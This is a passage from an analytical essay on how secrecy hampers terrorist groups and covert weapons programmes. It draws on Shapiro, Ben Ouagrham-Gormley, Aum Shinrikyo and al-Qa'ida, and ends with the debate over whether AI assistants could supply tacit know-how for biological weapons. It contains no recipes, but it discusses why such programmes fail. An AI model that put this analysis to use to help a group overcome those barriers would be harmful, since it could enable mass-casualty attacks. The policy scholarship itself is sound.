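Shapiro's other cases compare groups that faced the same state at the same time, which makes it easier to separate the effect of police pressure from other influences. According to Marone, the Russian groups of 1878 to 1909 differed in how uncertain their operatives were about which attacks would help. The Northern Irish groups differed in how selective their violence had to be, and Fatah and Hamas differed in how far their members disagreed with their leaders. Shapiro finds the differences in organisation consistent with his theory. But with only two or three groups in each conflict, other differences between them could have had the same effect.

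*Uncertainty and Control in Russia*, the book's chapter on these groups, explains that Russia is a useful case partly because the archives of the tsar's secret police survived. The case also shows how central control can go wrong. Yevno Azef, who led the Socialist Revolutionaries' Combat Organization, was a paid police agent. *The Exposure of Azef, a Modern 'Judas'* describes the scandal as a mortal wound to the Combat Organization, after which the party never again had the strength to assassinate leading statesmen. Azef's betrayal of his own members differs from the problem in Shapiro's models, which is that members may betray the leader's wishes.

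Northern Ireland is a more direct problem for Shapiro's theory. Between 1976 and 1979, the Provisional IRA reorganised its military operations into cells and created a northern command, among other changes. Shapiro acknowledges that the group became more secure and efficient without losing much control. He attributes this to "new organizational technology" and says such innovations seem rare in terrorism. Marone asks what this technology was, how rare it is and whether the tradeoffs are less rigid than Shapiro claims. If Shapiro is right about the results, the tradeoff loosened, so it is not a fixed limit, even if most groups never find a way to relax it.

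### Safe havens and the attacks of 11 September 2001

McGahan (2015), in *Book Review*, reports that Shapiro calls al-Qa'ida, which carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, "the exception that proves the rule" that secrecy limits what covert groups can do. Before the attacks, al-Qa'ida could operate in Afghanistan with a degree of security that such groups no longer have. In Shapiro's model, a safe haven lowers c. Leaders can meet members, keep files and punish disobedience with little risk that the local authorities will intervene. Abu Hafs wrote his complaint about the air tickets during this period.

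A safe haven protects the people inside it, but the hijackers still had to live and travel in countries whose police might have caught them. Al-Qa'ida could do much of the work of choosing, training and supervising them before they left the haven, so it needed less contact with them later to control them.

The exception may also be less rare than Shapiro expected. In his 2013 article he wrote that terrorist organisations would never be more than a tolerable nuisance as long as intelligence and police agencies stayed vigilant. The following year Islamic State, which had grown out of the group that kept the Sinjar papers, captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, and it governed territory for several years. This is consistent with his argument that havens matter, but his forecast depended on no group acquiring another one.

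### Doing without control

A movement can avoid the exposure that comes with controlling its members by giving up most of that control. In the "leaderless resistance" that the American white supremacist Louis Beam promoted in 1992, leaders offer broad ideological guidance and have no other contact with the people who act on it, so investigators have no orders to intercept or expense claims to seize.

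A leaderless movement loses political direction. Shapiro gives the example of Russell Defreitas, the alleged leader of a plot against New York's John F. Kennedy airport that the authorities disrupted in 2007. Defreitas believed that Americans' love of Kennedy made the airport a good target: "It's like you can kill the man twice." An informed leader might have told him that he was misjudging public opinion. Leaderless movements also find it hard to stop. A leader who wants to negotiate has little to offer a government if followers will carry on regardless.

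These losses matter less to a movement that does not care much which targets its followers attack. In the model, b is then low, so even a small loss of security makes orders not worth sending. Shapiro's argument is strongest for groups like the Provisional IRA, which needed public support and could lose it through the wrong attack.

A lone actor has no agency problem, since the planner and the operative are the same person. That may partly explain why true or possible lone actors did relatively well in START's 2017 data on American jihadist plots. But a lone actor also has nobody to share the work, supply missing skills or question a bad plan.

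### What better information could and could not fix

Shapiro's theory combines problems that better information would affect differently. If members share their leader's goals but don't know which attacks would advance them, understanding the political situation better would let them act well with fewer orders. Better information would also help units like Bradley's avoid getting in each other's way, if they could get it without additional risky contact.

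Conflicting aims are harder to deal with because they make information less trustworthy. Suppose a leader and an operative rate violence on a scale from 0 to 10, and the operative always wants two points more than the leader. If the leader wants 5 and says so, he gets 7. He therefore says 3, but the operative learns to expect this and adjusts. Shapiro shows that unless the leader can punish disobedience, fully honest messages cannot last and only vague ones, such as "less" or "more", remain believable. Precise information can even make disobedience more attractive, because an operative who knows exactly what the leader knows can use that knowledge to pursue her own aim.

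Better monitoring is only a partial remedy. It would help a leader tell theft or disobedience from bad luck, but he would still have to punish the person responsible, and Ervine's leaders were afraid to do that even when they knew what their members had done.

Two disputes in Jemaah Islamiyah, an Indonesian Islamist group, illustrate the difference. In 1999 its leader ordered members to send fighters to communal violence in Ambon. They resisted for several months because they thought the conflict was political, not religious. Better information about Ambon might have settled the argument, although both sides had seen the same facts and interpreted them differently. In 2004 Noordin Top, who led a breakaway faction, asked a commander in the group's main military wing for men, money and explosives to attack Americans and their allies. The commander knew what Noordin wanted but did not share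 his aims, and he refused, saying, "I have a different understanding of jihad than he does."

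## How does secrecy weaken technical expertise?

A leader's followers may all share his aims without any of them knowing how to do the work. Secrecy makes this more likely because people learn difficult technical work from one another, and a covert programme has to limit their contact. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, made this argument in *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012) and developed it in a 2015 book of the same name, for which she interviewed people who had worked in the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes.

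She was trying to explain why governments that had the right materials, equipment and scientific information to make biological weapons spent decades on programmes with disappointing results. American officials had been saying since the 1980s that these were all anyone needed. Her explanation is that the governments lacked the know-how to use what they had, or lacked an organisation in which that know-how could spread.

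### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a January 2024 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley illustrates tacit knowledge with a story from physics. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported such high measurements of sapphire quality that Western colleagues suspected them of lying. After the Soviet Union broke up, one of these scientists visited a British laboratory and demonstrated his method, which involved hanging the sapphire from a greased thread. The British had been using animal grease, while he ran the thread behind his ear or under his nose to pick up oil from his skin. After about a year of practice, the British could match the Soviet results.

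The visit gave them a detail they had been missing. It also showed them that the result was possible, which gave them a reason to persist through a year of failures. A covert group can seldom invite such a visitor.

A team that works together develops some know-how that no single member has in full. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls this communal knowledge. For example, one person may know how to carry out a step, while another knows which earlier decision tends to make it go wrong. If the team splits up, the members keep their own skills, but the communal knowledge tends to disappear.

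This idea changed her mind about a policy she had thought sensible. After the Soviet collapse, Western governments paid former weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they would not sell their skills abroad. She concluded that the policy worked well for expertise that belonged to individuals, but that keeping teams together on similar work preserved the collective expertise that the governments wanted to fade.

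Her main example of a failed transfer comes from the Soviet programme. A Russian institute sent a weapon design and about 400 pages of documents to a production site at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The staff there tried for two years and failed. Scientists from the institute then came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three more years. Both sites belonged to the same programme and the designers were available to help, so the first two years show how little the documents conveyed rather than the effects of secrecy. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production site in Kazakhstan, similarly concludes that money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure were not enough.

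Even excellent scientists needed years to learn this kind of work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports that leading civilian virologists at one new Soviet institute took about five years, with experienced weapons scientists teaching them. American veterans, who had started without such teachers, told her they had needed about two decades.

These are recollections, and her interviewees did not always stress the difficulty. When she asked former weapons scientists from both countries whether terrorists could do the same, they first said it would be easy. They changed their minds after she asked them to go through the work stage by stage. She takes this as a sign that experts overlook how much they know. That is plausible, but people may also exaggerate obstacles when an interviewer keeps asking about them.

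### What hiding does to a team

To limit what any one person can give away, managers of a covert programme divide the staff into compartments and tell each person only what the job requires. A scientist who is stuck may then not know that someone elsewhere in the programme has already solved the problem. Compartments make it hard to learn who knows what. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of four reviews of a book with its author's response, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery highlights the author's account of people who learn this by moving around a programme.

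Suppose, for example, that a group has six specialists, and that solving each problem requires a particular pair of them to compare notes. Six people form 15 pairs. If the leader separates them into three compartments of two, only 3 of those pairs can talk. If the problems are spread evenly among the pairs, the group can now solve only a fifth of them, even though it has the same specialists with the same skills.

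Leaders of a secret programme also need appointees who will not defect or talk to a foreign intelligence service, and the most loyal candidate is often not the most competent. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the example of a dentist who ran one of the South African programme's facilities because he was loyal to the programme's head. She adds that appointees who lack the skills for the job may increase secrecy to hide their failures.

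Secrecy also limits contact with outsiders. Scientists in open laboratories can compare methods with colleagues elsewhere, learn from visitors, and hear from critics when their results look wrong. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that covert programmes lose much of this contact, which can lead to bad science.

Fear of discovery can also interrupt the work. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, a later article, she writes that the prospect of an inspection or police activity has led programmes to pause work, move equipment and sometimes destroy documents. This is one reason she wants inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. She thinks they would be useful even if they never caught anyone in the act.

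### Four state programmes

Montgomery wished the book had included a table comparing its cases. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that a table might oversimplify the causes, which interact in complex ways. The table below, which uses the book's estimates of money and time, is therefore only a rough guide to which problems she links to secrecy.

| Programme | Money and time | Problems linked to secrecy | Other problems |
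|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About $35 billion over some 60 years | Few links between institutes; higher costs and poorer science once the programme was illegal | Political interference, rigid planning, shortages, fear of punishment |
| United States | About $700 million over 27 years | Not among the main causes | Low priority, divided control, repeated reorganisation |
| Iraq | About 20 years; over $80 million in the last five | Restricted contact; loyal staff in place of competent ones | Violent interference, little relevant expertise, interruptions |
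| South Africa | Over $30 million over 12 years | Loyal appointees without relevant expertise | A director who used the programme for personal gain |

Spending is a poor guide to results here. The Soviet Union spent about fifty times as much as the United States, although the estimates cover different periods and may not be in comparable dollars. The Soviet programme also started 20 years earlier, yet Ben Ouagrham-Gormley judges that the two programmes had achieved about the same by the 1960s.

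The American case shows that a programme can fall short for reasons other than secrecy. The American programme ended in 1969, before the convention, so its managers were not hiding a treaty breach, and they could draw on scientists from leading universities. It still failed to produce weapons that met the military's requirements. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames weak political support and poor coordination, and notes that nobody explained the scientists' needs to the politicians and officers who controlled the programme's funding. General Leslie Groves did this for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

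The Soviet bioweapons programme expanded greatly after the Biological Weapons Convention made it illegal, but in its last two decades it failed to produce the genetically engineered weapons that had become its main goal. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes part of this failure to secrecy, since the authorities avoided links between institutes so that nobody would know too much. But the goal had also become harder, and the KGB and the Communist Party continued to interfere in scientific decisions, so comparing the programme before and after the convention cannot show how much harm secrecy alone did.

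The effects of politics and secrecy are especially hard to separate in Iraq. In her interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says loyal people replaced competent ones because the programme had to stay hidden. Jacques Hymans, another reviewer, says the regime wanted committed members of the ruling Ba'ath party. Dictators also promote loyalists in organisations that have nothing to hide, so some of these appointments might have happened even without the need for secrecy.

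In South Africa, by contrast, scientists were free from political and military interference, but the director, Wouter Basson, used this freedom to enrich himself. This is the kind of agency problem Shapiro describes. Secrecy may have made it worse by keeping auditors away, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses the case to argue instead that leaving scientists alone does not guarantee good work.

### Is secrecy really to blame?

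Hymans accepts that these weapons are very difficult to make but complains that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book lacks an exact definition of success. Armies want weapons that work predictably and spare their own troops, and a programme that fails by this standard may still be very dangerous. He points out that South Africa did achieve its main assigned task of supplying poisons for assassinations. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that she defined success in a footnote as a working weapon that can cause mass casualties. By that definition, the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded, while Iraq and South Africa did not. The definition suits her purpose, but it makes her cases weaker evidence about groups with smaller ambitions. Philip Egert, another reviewer, adds that terrorists can choose simple methods that already work instead of a slow and uncertain project.

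Hymans also asks how the Soviet programme achieved anything if its organisation was as bad as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says. He suggests that its size and fragmentation may have helped, because scientists in a sprawling system could escape Moscow's attention, while those in the small Iraqi programme could not escape Saddam Hussein's. If so, the divisions that blocked the exchange of knowledge also protected the scientists who had it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagrees. She says that Soviet scientists were far from autonomous, and credits the successes to some directors and politicians who overcame the system's faults. Their advances then failed to spread because the programme was so fragmented.

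The podcast's interviewer raised an objection that I think is more serious. The people who have sought banned weapons have mostly been dictators, corrupt officials or cults such as Japan's Aum Shinrikyo, and they might have run any laboratory badly. If management was the main problem, a better manager could succeed in secret. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that the programmes that failed had also started without suitable expertise, and that secrecy would push even leaders of competent scientists to choose people for loyalty. None of her covert cases was well managed throughout, so they cannot show whether a well-managed secret programme would succeed.

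The Manhattan Project suggests that secrecy doesn't have to ruin technical work. The project kept its work from outsiders but let many of its scientists talk to one another. Montgomery credits Robert Oppenheimer, who directed its Los Alamos laboratory, with minimizing bureaucracy and encouraging exchange between different parts of the project. The project also had a government to protect it, much as al-Qa'ida had a haven in Afghanistan. A group hiding from its own government would find this much harder to arrange.

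Compartmentalization may be less of a problem for a group of five, since its members can meet and tell each other everything. But five people have few skills between them, so the group probably loses more by being unable to safely consult outside teachers and critics.

### Can know-how be put into words?

This argument depends on the assumption that people must learn the know-how from other people. Lynn Eden, who introduced the reviews, asked whether it would hold for new gene-editing methods and added, "And, how would we know?" Montgomery thought the Soviet experience was a poor test of what genetic engineering could do, because the programme was so badly run that it might have wasted any technology.

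Brent and McKelvey (2025), who work with the American research organisation RAND, argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher's account of the paper, traces the idea of tacit knowledge to the economist Friedrich Hayek and the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. It also explains the main step in the argument, which is that know-how is no longer tacit once someone has put it into words. Brent and McKelvey therefore break "tacit knowledge" down into separate abilities and ask which of them a language model could describe. If a model could describe most of them, a covert group could use it to get know-how that previously had to come from a person.

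Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right terrorist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no formal scientific training and relied heavily on what he found online. Brent and McKelvey consider his task more complex than the laboratory biology they have in mind. The case is good evidence that a determined person can sometimes manage without a teacher, but weaker evidence that know-how can be written down. Breivik also had to make his own choices and solve unexpected problems, and he may have learned through practice some of what he could not get from reading. His is also a single successful case, and people who tried to teach themselves and gave up would have left fewer records.

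Brent and McKelvey also questioned three language models from 2024 about a virology task and judged their guidance accurate. This doesn't show that a beginner could act on it. An earlier version of the paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), adds that existing tests don't measure how much AI could help people who are already skilled.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that this definition of tacit knowledge is too narrow. She agrees that people can put some of it into words, particularly when they work side by side. But some personal skill is unconscious, so people do not know they have anything to explain, and communal knowledge is spread across a group. An AI system still provides only instructions, and beginners may be unable to tell when these are wrong or how to adapt them to local conditions. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera similarly argues that laboratory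 skills depend on muscle memory and the senses, which people develop through hands-on mentorship.

She also expects AI to create new difficulties. According to George Mason University's (2024) summary of her interview, new tools "require new forms of expertise to solve the problems that they create". She mentions a former student's finding that a common laboratory machine automated only one step of its task and left people to deal with the problems it caused. Users of commercial laboratory kits often ask colleagues how they solved a problem, then find that the solution doesn't work in their own laboratory. Nuclear programmes have had similar trouble. Inspectors in Libya found uranium enrichment equipment still in its delivery crates, and nobody there knew how to use it.

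In this 2024 reply, she pointed to chatbots that invented quotations and sources, a fault that better models can reduce. She also doubted that a machine could learn to judge by eye whether cells were healthy, a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Her point about communal knowledge depends less on how good the models are. A model might explain each specialist's work perfectly and still lack what one particular team had learned from its own failures, unless the team supplied that information.

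The sapphire story supports both sides. The secret of the grease fits into one sentence, so a language model could pass it on if somebody had written it down. But the British scientists still needed about a year of practice after learning it.

### Turning the dispute into an experiment

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research and found that studies were at an early stage and often speculative or limited in their methods. It called for a clear account of how AI could increase the risk and a robust way to test that account. Brent and McKelvey want better benchmarks of the guidance models give. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants researchers to observe what scientists can actually do with AI and where they get stuck.

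Put as a question, the dispute is whether people without relevant training or experienced colleagues can complete difficult practical work more often with an AI assistant than with the internet alone. Researchers could test this on harmless tasks. Adding a group with a human teacher would show how much of the teacher's contribution the assistant can replace. If I, A and M are the shares of beginners who succeed with the internet, an AI assistant and a human mentor, then

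share of the mentor's advantage replaced = (A − I) / (M − I)

Suppose 10% of people succeed with the internet and 60% with a mentor. An assistant that raises the success rate to 15% has replaced a tenth of the mentor's advantage, and one that raises it to 50% has replaced four fifths. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's theory predicts a low share for beginners and perhaps a higher one for people with some training, who can judge the advice. Brent and McKelvey's argument predicts a high share wherever words can convey the necessary skills.

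A trial of a few days might miss much of what a mentor contributes, and so make the assistant look like a better substitute than it is. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites research suggesting that skills people cannot put into words take several months to a year to pass on.

Testing communal knowledge would require teams of specialists. Researchers could give each team a shared task, forbid some teams to talk among themselves, and give half of those teams an AI assistant. In the example of the six specialists, researchers would check whether the assistant raised the share of problems solved above a fifth, and whether it could do so without carrying information between the compartments. If it had to carry information, the team would regain competence by giving up some of the separation meant to protect it.

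## What do the failed weapons programmes of violent groups show?

Nobody can run such a trial on covert groups that are really planning harm, so the nearest substitute is the history of the few violent groups that attempted difficult scientific work in secret. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, left the fullest record. On 20 March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Before that, the cult had spent several years on biological weapons that appear to have harmed nobody.

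Most of what researchers know about the cult's biological programme comes from its former leaders, some of them on death row. Yuki, Hough and colleagues interviewed and corresponded with them for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led the project, told VICE that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 people were debating whether terrorists could build such weapons, when one group had already tried. Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that apparently nobody had previously questioned the members in detail about the biological work, because the Japanese authorities were more interested in the weapons that had killed people. Bleek helped with the early stages of the project, so his review is not an independent check on it.

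The record also has a large gap because the head of the biological programme refused to be interviewed. Researchers now have fewer people to interview, since Japan hanged Asahara, the cult's leader, and six other members in July 2018 (The Strategist, *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*, 2018).

### A public cult with a secret core

Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Chizuo Matsumoto, who later called himself Shoko Asahara, founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties there and offices in Germany, Russia and the United States. Estimates of its wealth run from $300 million to more than $1 billion. It also had scientists, and the Los Angeles Times' *Police Probe Focuses on Sect’s In-House Corps of Elite Scientists* (1995) reports that the police investigation soon centred on a group of them in what the cult called its Science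 and Technology Ministry.

Most covert groups have to recruit quietly, but Aum could recruit in public because joining it was legal. It could then choose people for illegal work from thousands of members who already revered its leader, Asahara. About a dozen members of his inner circle personally carried out the murders and attacks. Ordinary members helped to staff the weapons facilities, probably often without knowing what they were for. The risk of exposure depends more on how many people know the secret than on how many belong to the organisation. If each person who knows has a 2% chance of exposing it in a year, the invented rate from the earlier table, a dozen people have about a 22% chance of exposing it within a year, while 10,000 would be practically certain to.

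The inner circle became hard to leave. In late 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual exercise, and Asahara had the body secretly disposed of because he feared attention from the authorities. The dead man's best friend became disillusioned and tried to leave the cult early the next year, and members killed him. A few months later they killed a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. Bleek argues that taking part in such crimes bound the inner circle together, because anyone who wanted to leave was already a criminal. Members also held incriminating information about one another, as in Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model, though no one had chosen to reveal it.

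This kept the secret well but cut members off from anyone who might have corrected them. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a former doctor who had taken part in the lawyer's murder, told Danzig that he had gone to Asahara in anguish over the killing. Asahara locked him in a small cell for a month with videos of his own preaching. Danzig concluded that life in the cult left its members "without any independent reference".

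Asahara was misinformed too. According to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), the leaders of the weapons projects did much of the daily work themselves, even driving the trucks, and often exaggerated their progress to please him. Shapiro's models leave out this kind of agency problem, in which operatives share the leader's goals but lie to him about their progress. Secrecy is only part of the explanation, because followers of a self-declared messiah might flatter him even in an organisation with nothing to hide. But an open organisation would have had outside scientists to contradict them.

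### What did hiding cost Aum?

Secrecy hampered Aum's biological work most clearly at the start. Bleek reports that the group twice decided against getting what it needed from legitimate suppliers, apparently for fear that the police could trace a later attack back to it. Aum had to improvise instead of placing an order as a lawful laboratory could, which made the work harder.

A false alarm then set Aum back further. In the autumn of 1990, police arrested three of its leaders for fraud in the purchase of some land, not knowing that the cult was building chemical weapons facilities there. According to a senior member, the leaders took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. The biological programme did not restart in earnest until 1992. "Paranoia is an important disruptive factor," Danzig said when he presented the report. Ben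 Ouagrham-Gormley found the same pattern in state programmes. But Bleek attributes the timing of the restart to Asahara's whims, so fear cannot explain the whole gap.

Failure was also risky for Aum, because it had to keep trying. Fox News' *Study* quotes the report's conclusion that "trial and error entail risk and, in this case, provoked disruption". In 1993, neighbours of one of the cult's buildings complained about a foul smell. Police visited and took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

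It is hard to argue that effective policing held Aum back. The report called the police pursuit of the cult "remarkably lax". Asahara talked repeatedly about sarin in his sermons in April 1993. A year later, lawyers who campaigned against the cult took his statements to the police in Kanagawa, who did little about them. Bleek blames both inept policing and strict laws protecting religious organisations.

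Aum was therefore careless about some secrets and too cautious about others, and much of what it lost to secrecy resulted from its leaders overestimating a threat. In 1990 the police disrupted two weapons programmes without knowing they existed. This makes the intensity of the authorities' search an imperfect guide to how much a group loses to secrecy, because its members respond to the risk they believe they face.

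Aum dismantled its facilities in 1990 because it feared a raid, but in 1995 the same fear led it to attack. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, Asahara learned in March 1995 that a raid was likely and ordered the subway attack. The police raided the cult's buildings two days after the attack, made hundreds of arrests and caught Asahara in May. Between 80% and 90% of the members left. If the threat of exposure can make a group attack sooner, being easier to discover does not always make it less dangerous.

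### Why did one programme fail and the other kill?

Aum's biological programme failed, but its chemical programme made the sarin that killed a total of 20 people in attacks in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and in Tokyo. Both programmes had the same leader, the same wealth and the same lax policing, so none of these factors alone can explain their different results.

Danzig's explanation was that biological work depended more on hands-on experience and that the scientist in charge of it had trained in a different specialty. This agrees with the theory of tacit knowledge but leaves the role of secrecy unclear. Secrecy may have mattered little, because the wrong specialist was in charge anyway. Or it may have mattered most in this programme, because a scientist working outside his specialty has the most to gain from experienced colleagues, and Aum could not safely consult any. Comparing two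 programmes cannot settle this. The chemical programme was not a success by Aum's own standards either, since Asahara wanted to hasten the apocalypse.

Other researchers put more weight on the character of the cult. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, asked why the programme failed despite impressive resources and dedicated staff. In a 2016 case study, Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith point to fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership. Plenty of evidence supports this view. Members went to an archive in Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's papers for information on an earthquake machine. The cult also bought land in Australia, hoping to find uranium. Bleek describes its efforts to acquire weapons as a series of short-lived enthusiasms, pursued with little attention to technical difficulties.

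Secrecy made these faults harder to correct, because a scientist who doubted the earthquake machine could not ask an outsider's opinion or safely resign. But secrecy does not explain why Asahara had such ideas.

Bleek concludes that the biological failure was overdetermined, meaning that several obstacles each stood in the way, and overcoming one would have left the others. As an illustration, a group that must get past four independent obstacles, with a 20% chance at each, has a 0.16% chance of success (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Removing one obstacle raises that fivefold to 0.8%, but the group would still fail more than 99 times in 100. Removing two raises it to 4%. An adviser who solved one of Aum's problems could therefore have multiplied its chance of success without noticeably changing the outcome.

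The obstacles in a real organisation are unlikely to be independent. A better manager might have appointed a better specialist, listened to him and dropped the more fantastical projects, removing several obstacles at once. Bleek warns that later groups may be less inept, but he also warns against generalising from such a strange case.

### Groups that controlled territory

Al-Qa'ida and the Islamic State offer a rough test of how much the need for secrecy holds groups back, because both had places where the local authorities would not stop them. If secrecy was the main obstacle, they should have done considerably better than Aum.

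Before the 11 September 2001 attacks, al-Qa'ida worked in Afghanistan under Taliban protection. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes its biological effort there as "mildly serious", but poorly carried out and without results. Ayman al-Zawahiri, the group's second in command, took advice from two retired Pakistani scientists who had offered their services, but their field was nuclear science.

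Osama bin Laden also met the Pakistani nuclear scientist Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, who had lost his post in 1999 because of his militant views. Bin Laden told Mahmood he had material for a nuclear bomb, which was almost certainly untrue. Sellers had probably sold al-Qa'ida radioactive waste as bomb material. In November 2001 bin Laden told a journalist he had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent, but there is no sign that he had them.

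In Afghanistan, secrecy explains only part of the failure. Al-Qa'ida didn't need to hide from the police there, but it couldn't advertise for biologists, and the experts it heard from already sympathised with it. Outsiders could also detect its contact with them, as the CIA did when it found out about the meeting with Mahmood. A haven can shelter specialists, but the group still has to find them. The effort also had little time, because the American invasion in late 2001 took the haven away.

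Al-Qa'ida in Iraq, the group whose paperwork Shapiro studied, set off a series of crude chemical bombs between late 2006 and mid-2007. Charles Faddis, who ran the CIA's operations against the people responsible, said the explosions were killing the victims, not the chemical. Unlike the group in Japan, this one was under intense pressure, and American forces killed or captured many of the bomb-makers. But the campaign lasted only months, so it is hard to know whether the bombs were crude because the makers were on the run or because they lacked the knowledge to build better ones.

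The Islamic State is the strongest evidence against treating secrecy as the main explanation. At its height it had about 30,000 fighters, ruled more people than live in New York City, and could tax and extort them. Some 40,000 people came from around the world to join it. Between 2015 and 2017 it made a more ambitious attempt to produce chemical weapons, but the results were still below the standard of First World War armies.

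The Islamic State did not have to hide its existence, its recruitment or its aims, and it could give specialists buildings and salaries. But it was at war with several armies, and it presumably had to conceal weapons sites from aircraft even in cities it governed. Its specialists were also cut off from universities and other lawful laboratories. The case shows that money, people and territory were not enough for its weapons programme to succeed. It is weaker evidence of how the organisation would have done if it had not been at war.

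In smaller plots in Britain in 2003, Germany in 2018 and India in 2025, people with links to al-Qa'ida or the Islamic State tried to make a poison or gathered material for one. The authorities identified or arrested them before they could use it. Plotters who hold no territory can be discovered before anyone learns whether they were competent, so these cases cannot show whether incompetence would have stopped them anyway.

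### A scientist without a group

One person, working alone, seems to have carried out the most successful biological attack of this period. In the autumn of 2001, someone posted seven letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a government scientist who researched biological weapons, was solely responsible. He died in 2008, before any court had tested that conclusion.

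If the FBI was right, Ivins avoided the tradeoff where it is most severe. He had learned his profession openly, over many years and among colleagues, and his employer had provided the laboratory. He had to hide only the crime itself, and he had no accomplices. Aum had to build a secret organisation to do the work, and its scientists had to learn much of it in hiding.

This fits the theory that secrecy damages learning more than the use of what someone already knows. But Ivins's job gave him access to secure laboratories as well as knowledge, and Aum's scientists had no such access. That could explain as much as his knowledge does, and one case isn't enough to tell which mattered more. If access mattered more, an outsider with the same knowledge would have been much less dangerous. Ivins is also not typical of lone actors, most of whom have had no teachers and colleagues like his.

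### Simpler ways to kill

Violent groups may also have produced so few unconventional weapons because they rarely needed them. In 2016 a gunman inspired but never trained by the Islamic State killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, almost ten times as many as the anthrax letters and more than twice as many as Aum's two sarin attacks combined. On New Year's Day 2025, another Islamic State supporter killed 14 people in New Orleans with a truck. In May 2026, Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin observed that terrorists typically favour accessible, reliable technologies.

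If only a few groups try to build such weapons, there will be few successes even if the work is not especially hard, so a short list of failures is weaker evidence of a high technical barrier. A group that mainly wants to kill or frighten people can usually do so by ordinary means, so those that persist with exotic weapons will tend to have unusual motives, such as Asahara's wish to bring about the end of the world. Such leaders may also run a laboratory badly, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviewer suggested. The sample would then be biased by which groups choose these projects, as well as by what researchers can discover.

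However, the explanations based on simplicity and secrecy overlap. Simple attacks are attractive partly because they take few people and little preparation, which leaves less for anyone to notice. START's finding that American plots with many known preparatory acts rarely succeeded is consistent with this. A group may never attempt a difficult plan because its members expect to be caught. In that case, the need for secrecy has limited what the group can do, but there is no failed programme for historians to study.

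### Earlier warnings and the new one

After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, many American officials expected far worse. Vice-President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit. Prominent politicians and scholars predicted a mass-casualty attack with unconventional weapons within five or ten years. The fear that Saddam Hussein might give such weapons to terrorists was one of the reasons for the invasion of Iraq in 2003, but he had none. The war brought some of his former officials together with the militants of al-Qa'ida in Iraq, and so helped create the group that set off the chemical bombs.

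Reader (2012) reports in *Globally Aum* that Aum remained the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism for security services and policymakers even after 2001. It was an odd model for the threat, because few groups have had comparable money, membership or leadership. According to Bleek, Asahara himself concluded from his failures that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological terrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

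The predicted attack did not come in the next 25 years. This is good evidence that the forecasters overestimated the violent groups of the time, but weaker evidence about groups with better tools. Some people who think the earlier fears were exaggerated now think AI has made the danger real.

Of 79 jihadists responsible for five major attacks between 1993 and 2005, more than half had attended university, and more than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject. All the planners had degrees. If such people have a general scientific education but lack specialised knowledge, an AI assistant that supplies it could help them more than it would help an untrained person.

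New AI systems seem able to supply more technical expertise than earlier ones. In June 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that some AI systems now outperform PhD virologists on questions about technical laboratory procedures. Two months later, Stanford scientists announced that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses, none of them harmful to people. Warnings now come from people who build the technology, whereas politicians led the alarm over Iraq.

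That last point deserves some weight, because developers can test their models before anyone else. But they also benefit from a reputation for building powerful systems, and others besides politicians got the earlier forecasts wrong. The Stanford result came from trained scientists in a well-equipped laboratory, and answering questions well is not the same as doing the work. Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian, who study terrorism and AI, wrote in July 2026 that terrorists seldom pioneer technology but are "often capable adopters". If so, their slowness to take up a new technology is only mildly reassuring.

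How much AI changes the outlook depends on which explanation of the earlier failures is right. If Aum's biological programme failed mainly because its head lacked the right experience, expert advice might have helped it a good deal. If the main cause was Asahara's whims or his followers' false reports, the organisation would have made poor use of the same advice. A group satisfied with guns and trucks would have little reason to ask for such advice.

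## Why might an AI assistant change the tradeoff?

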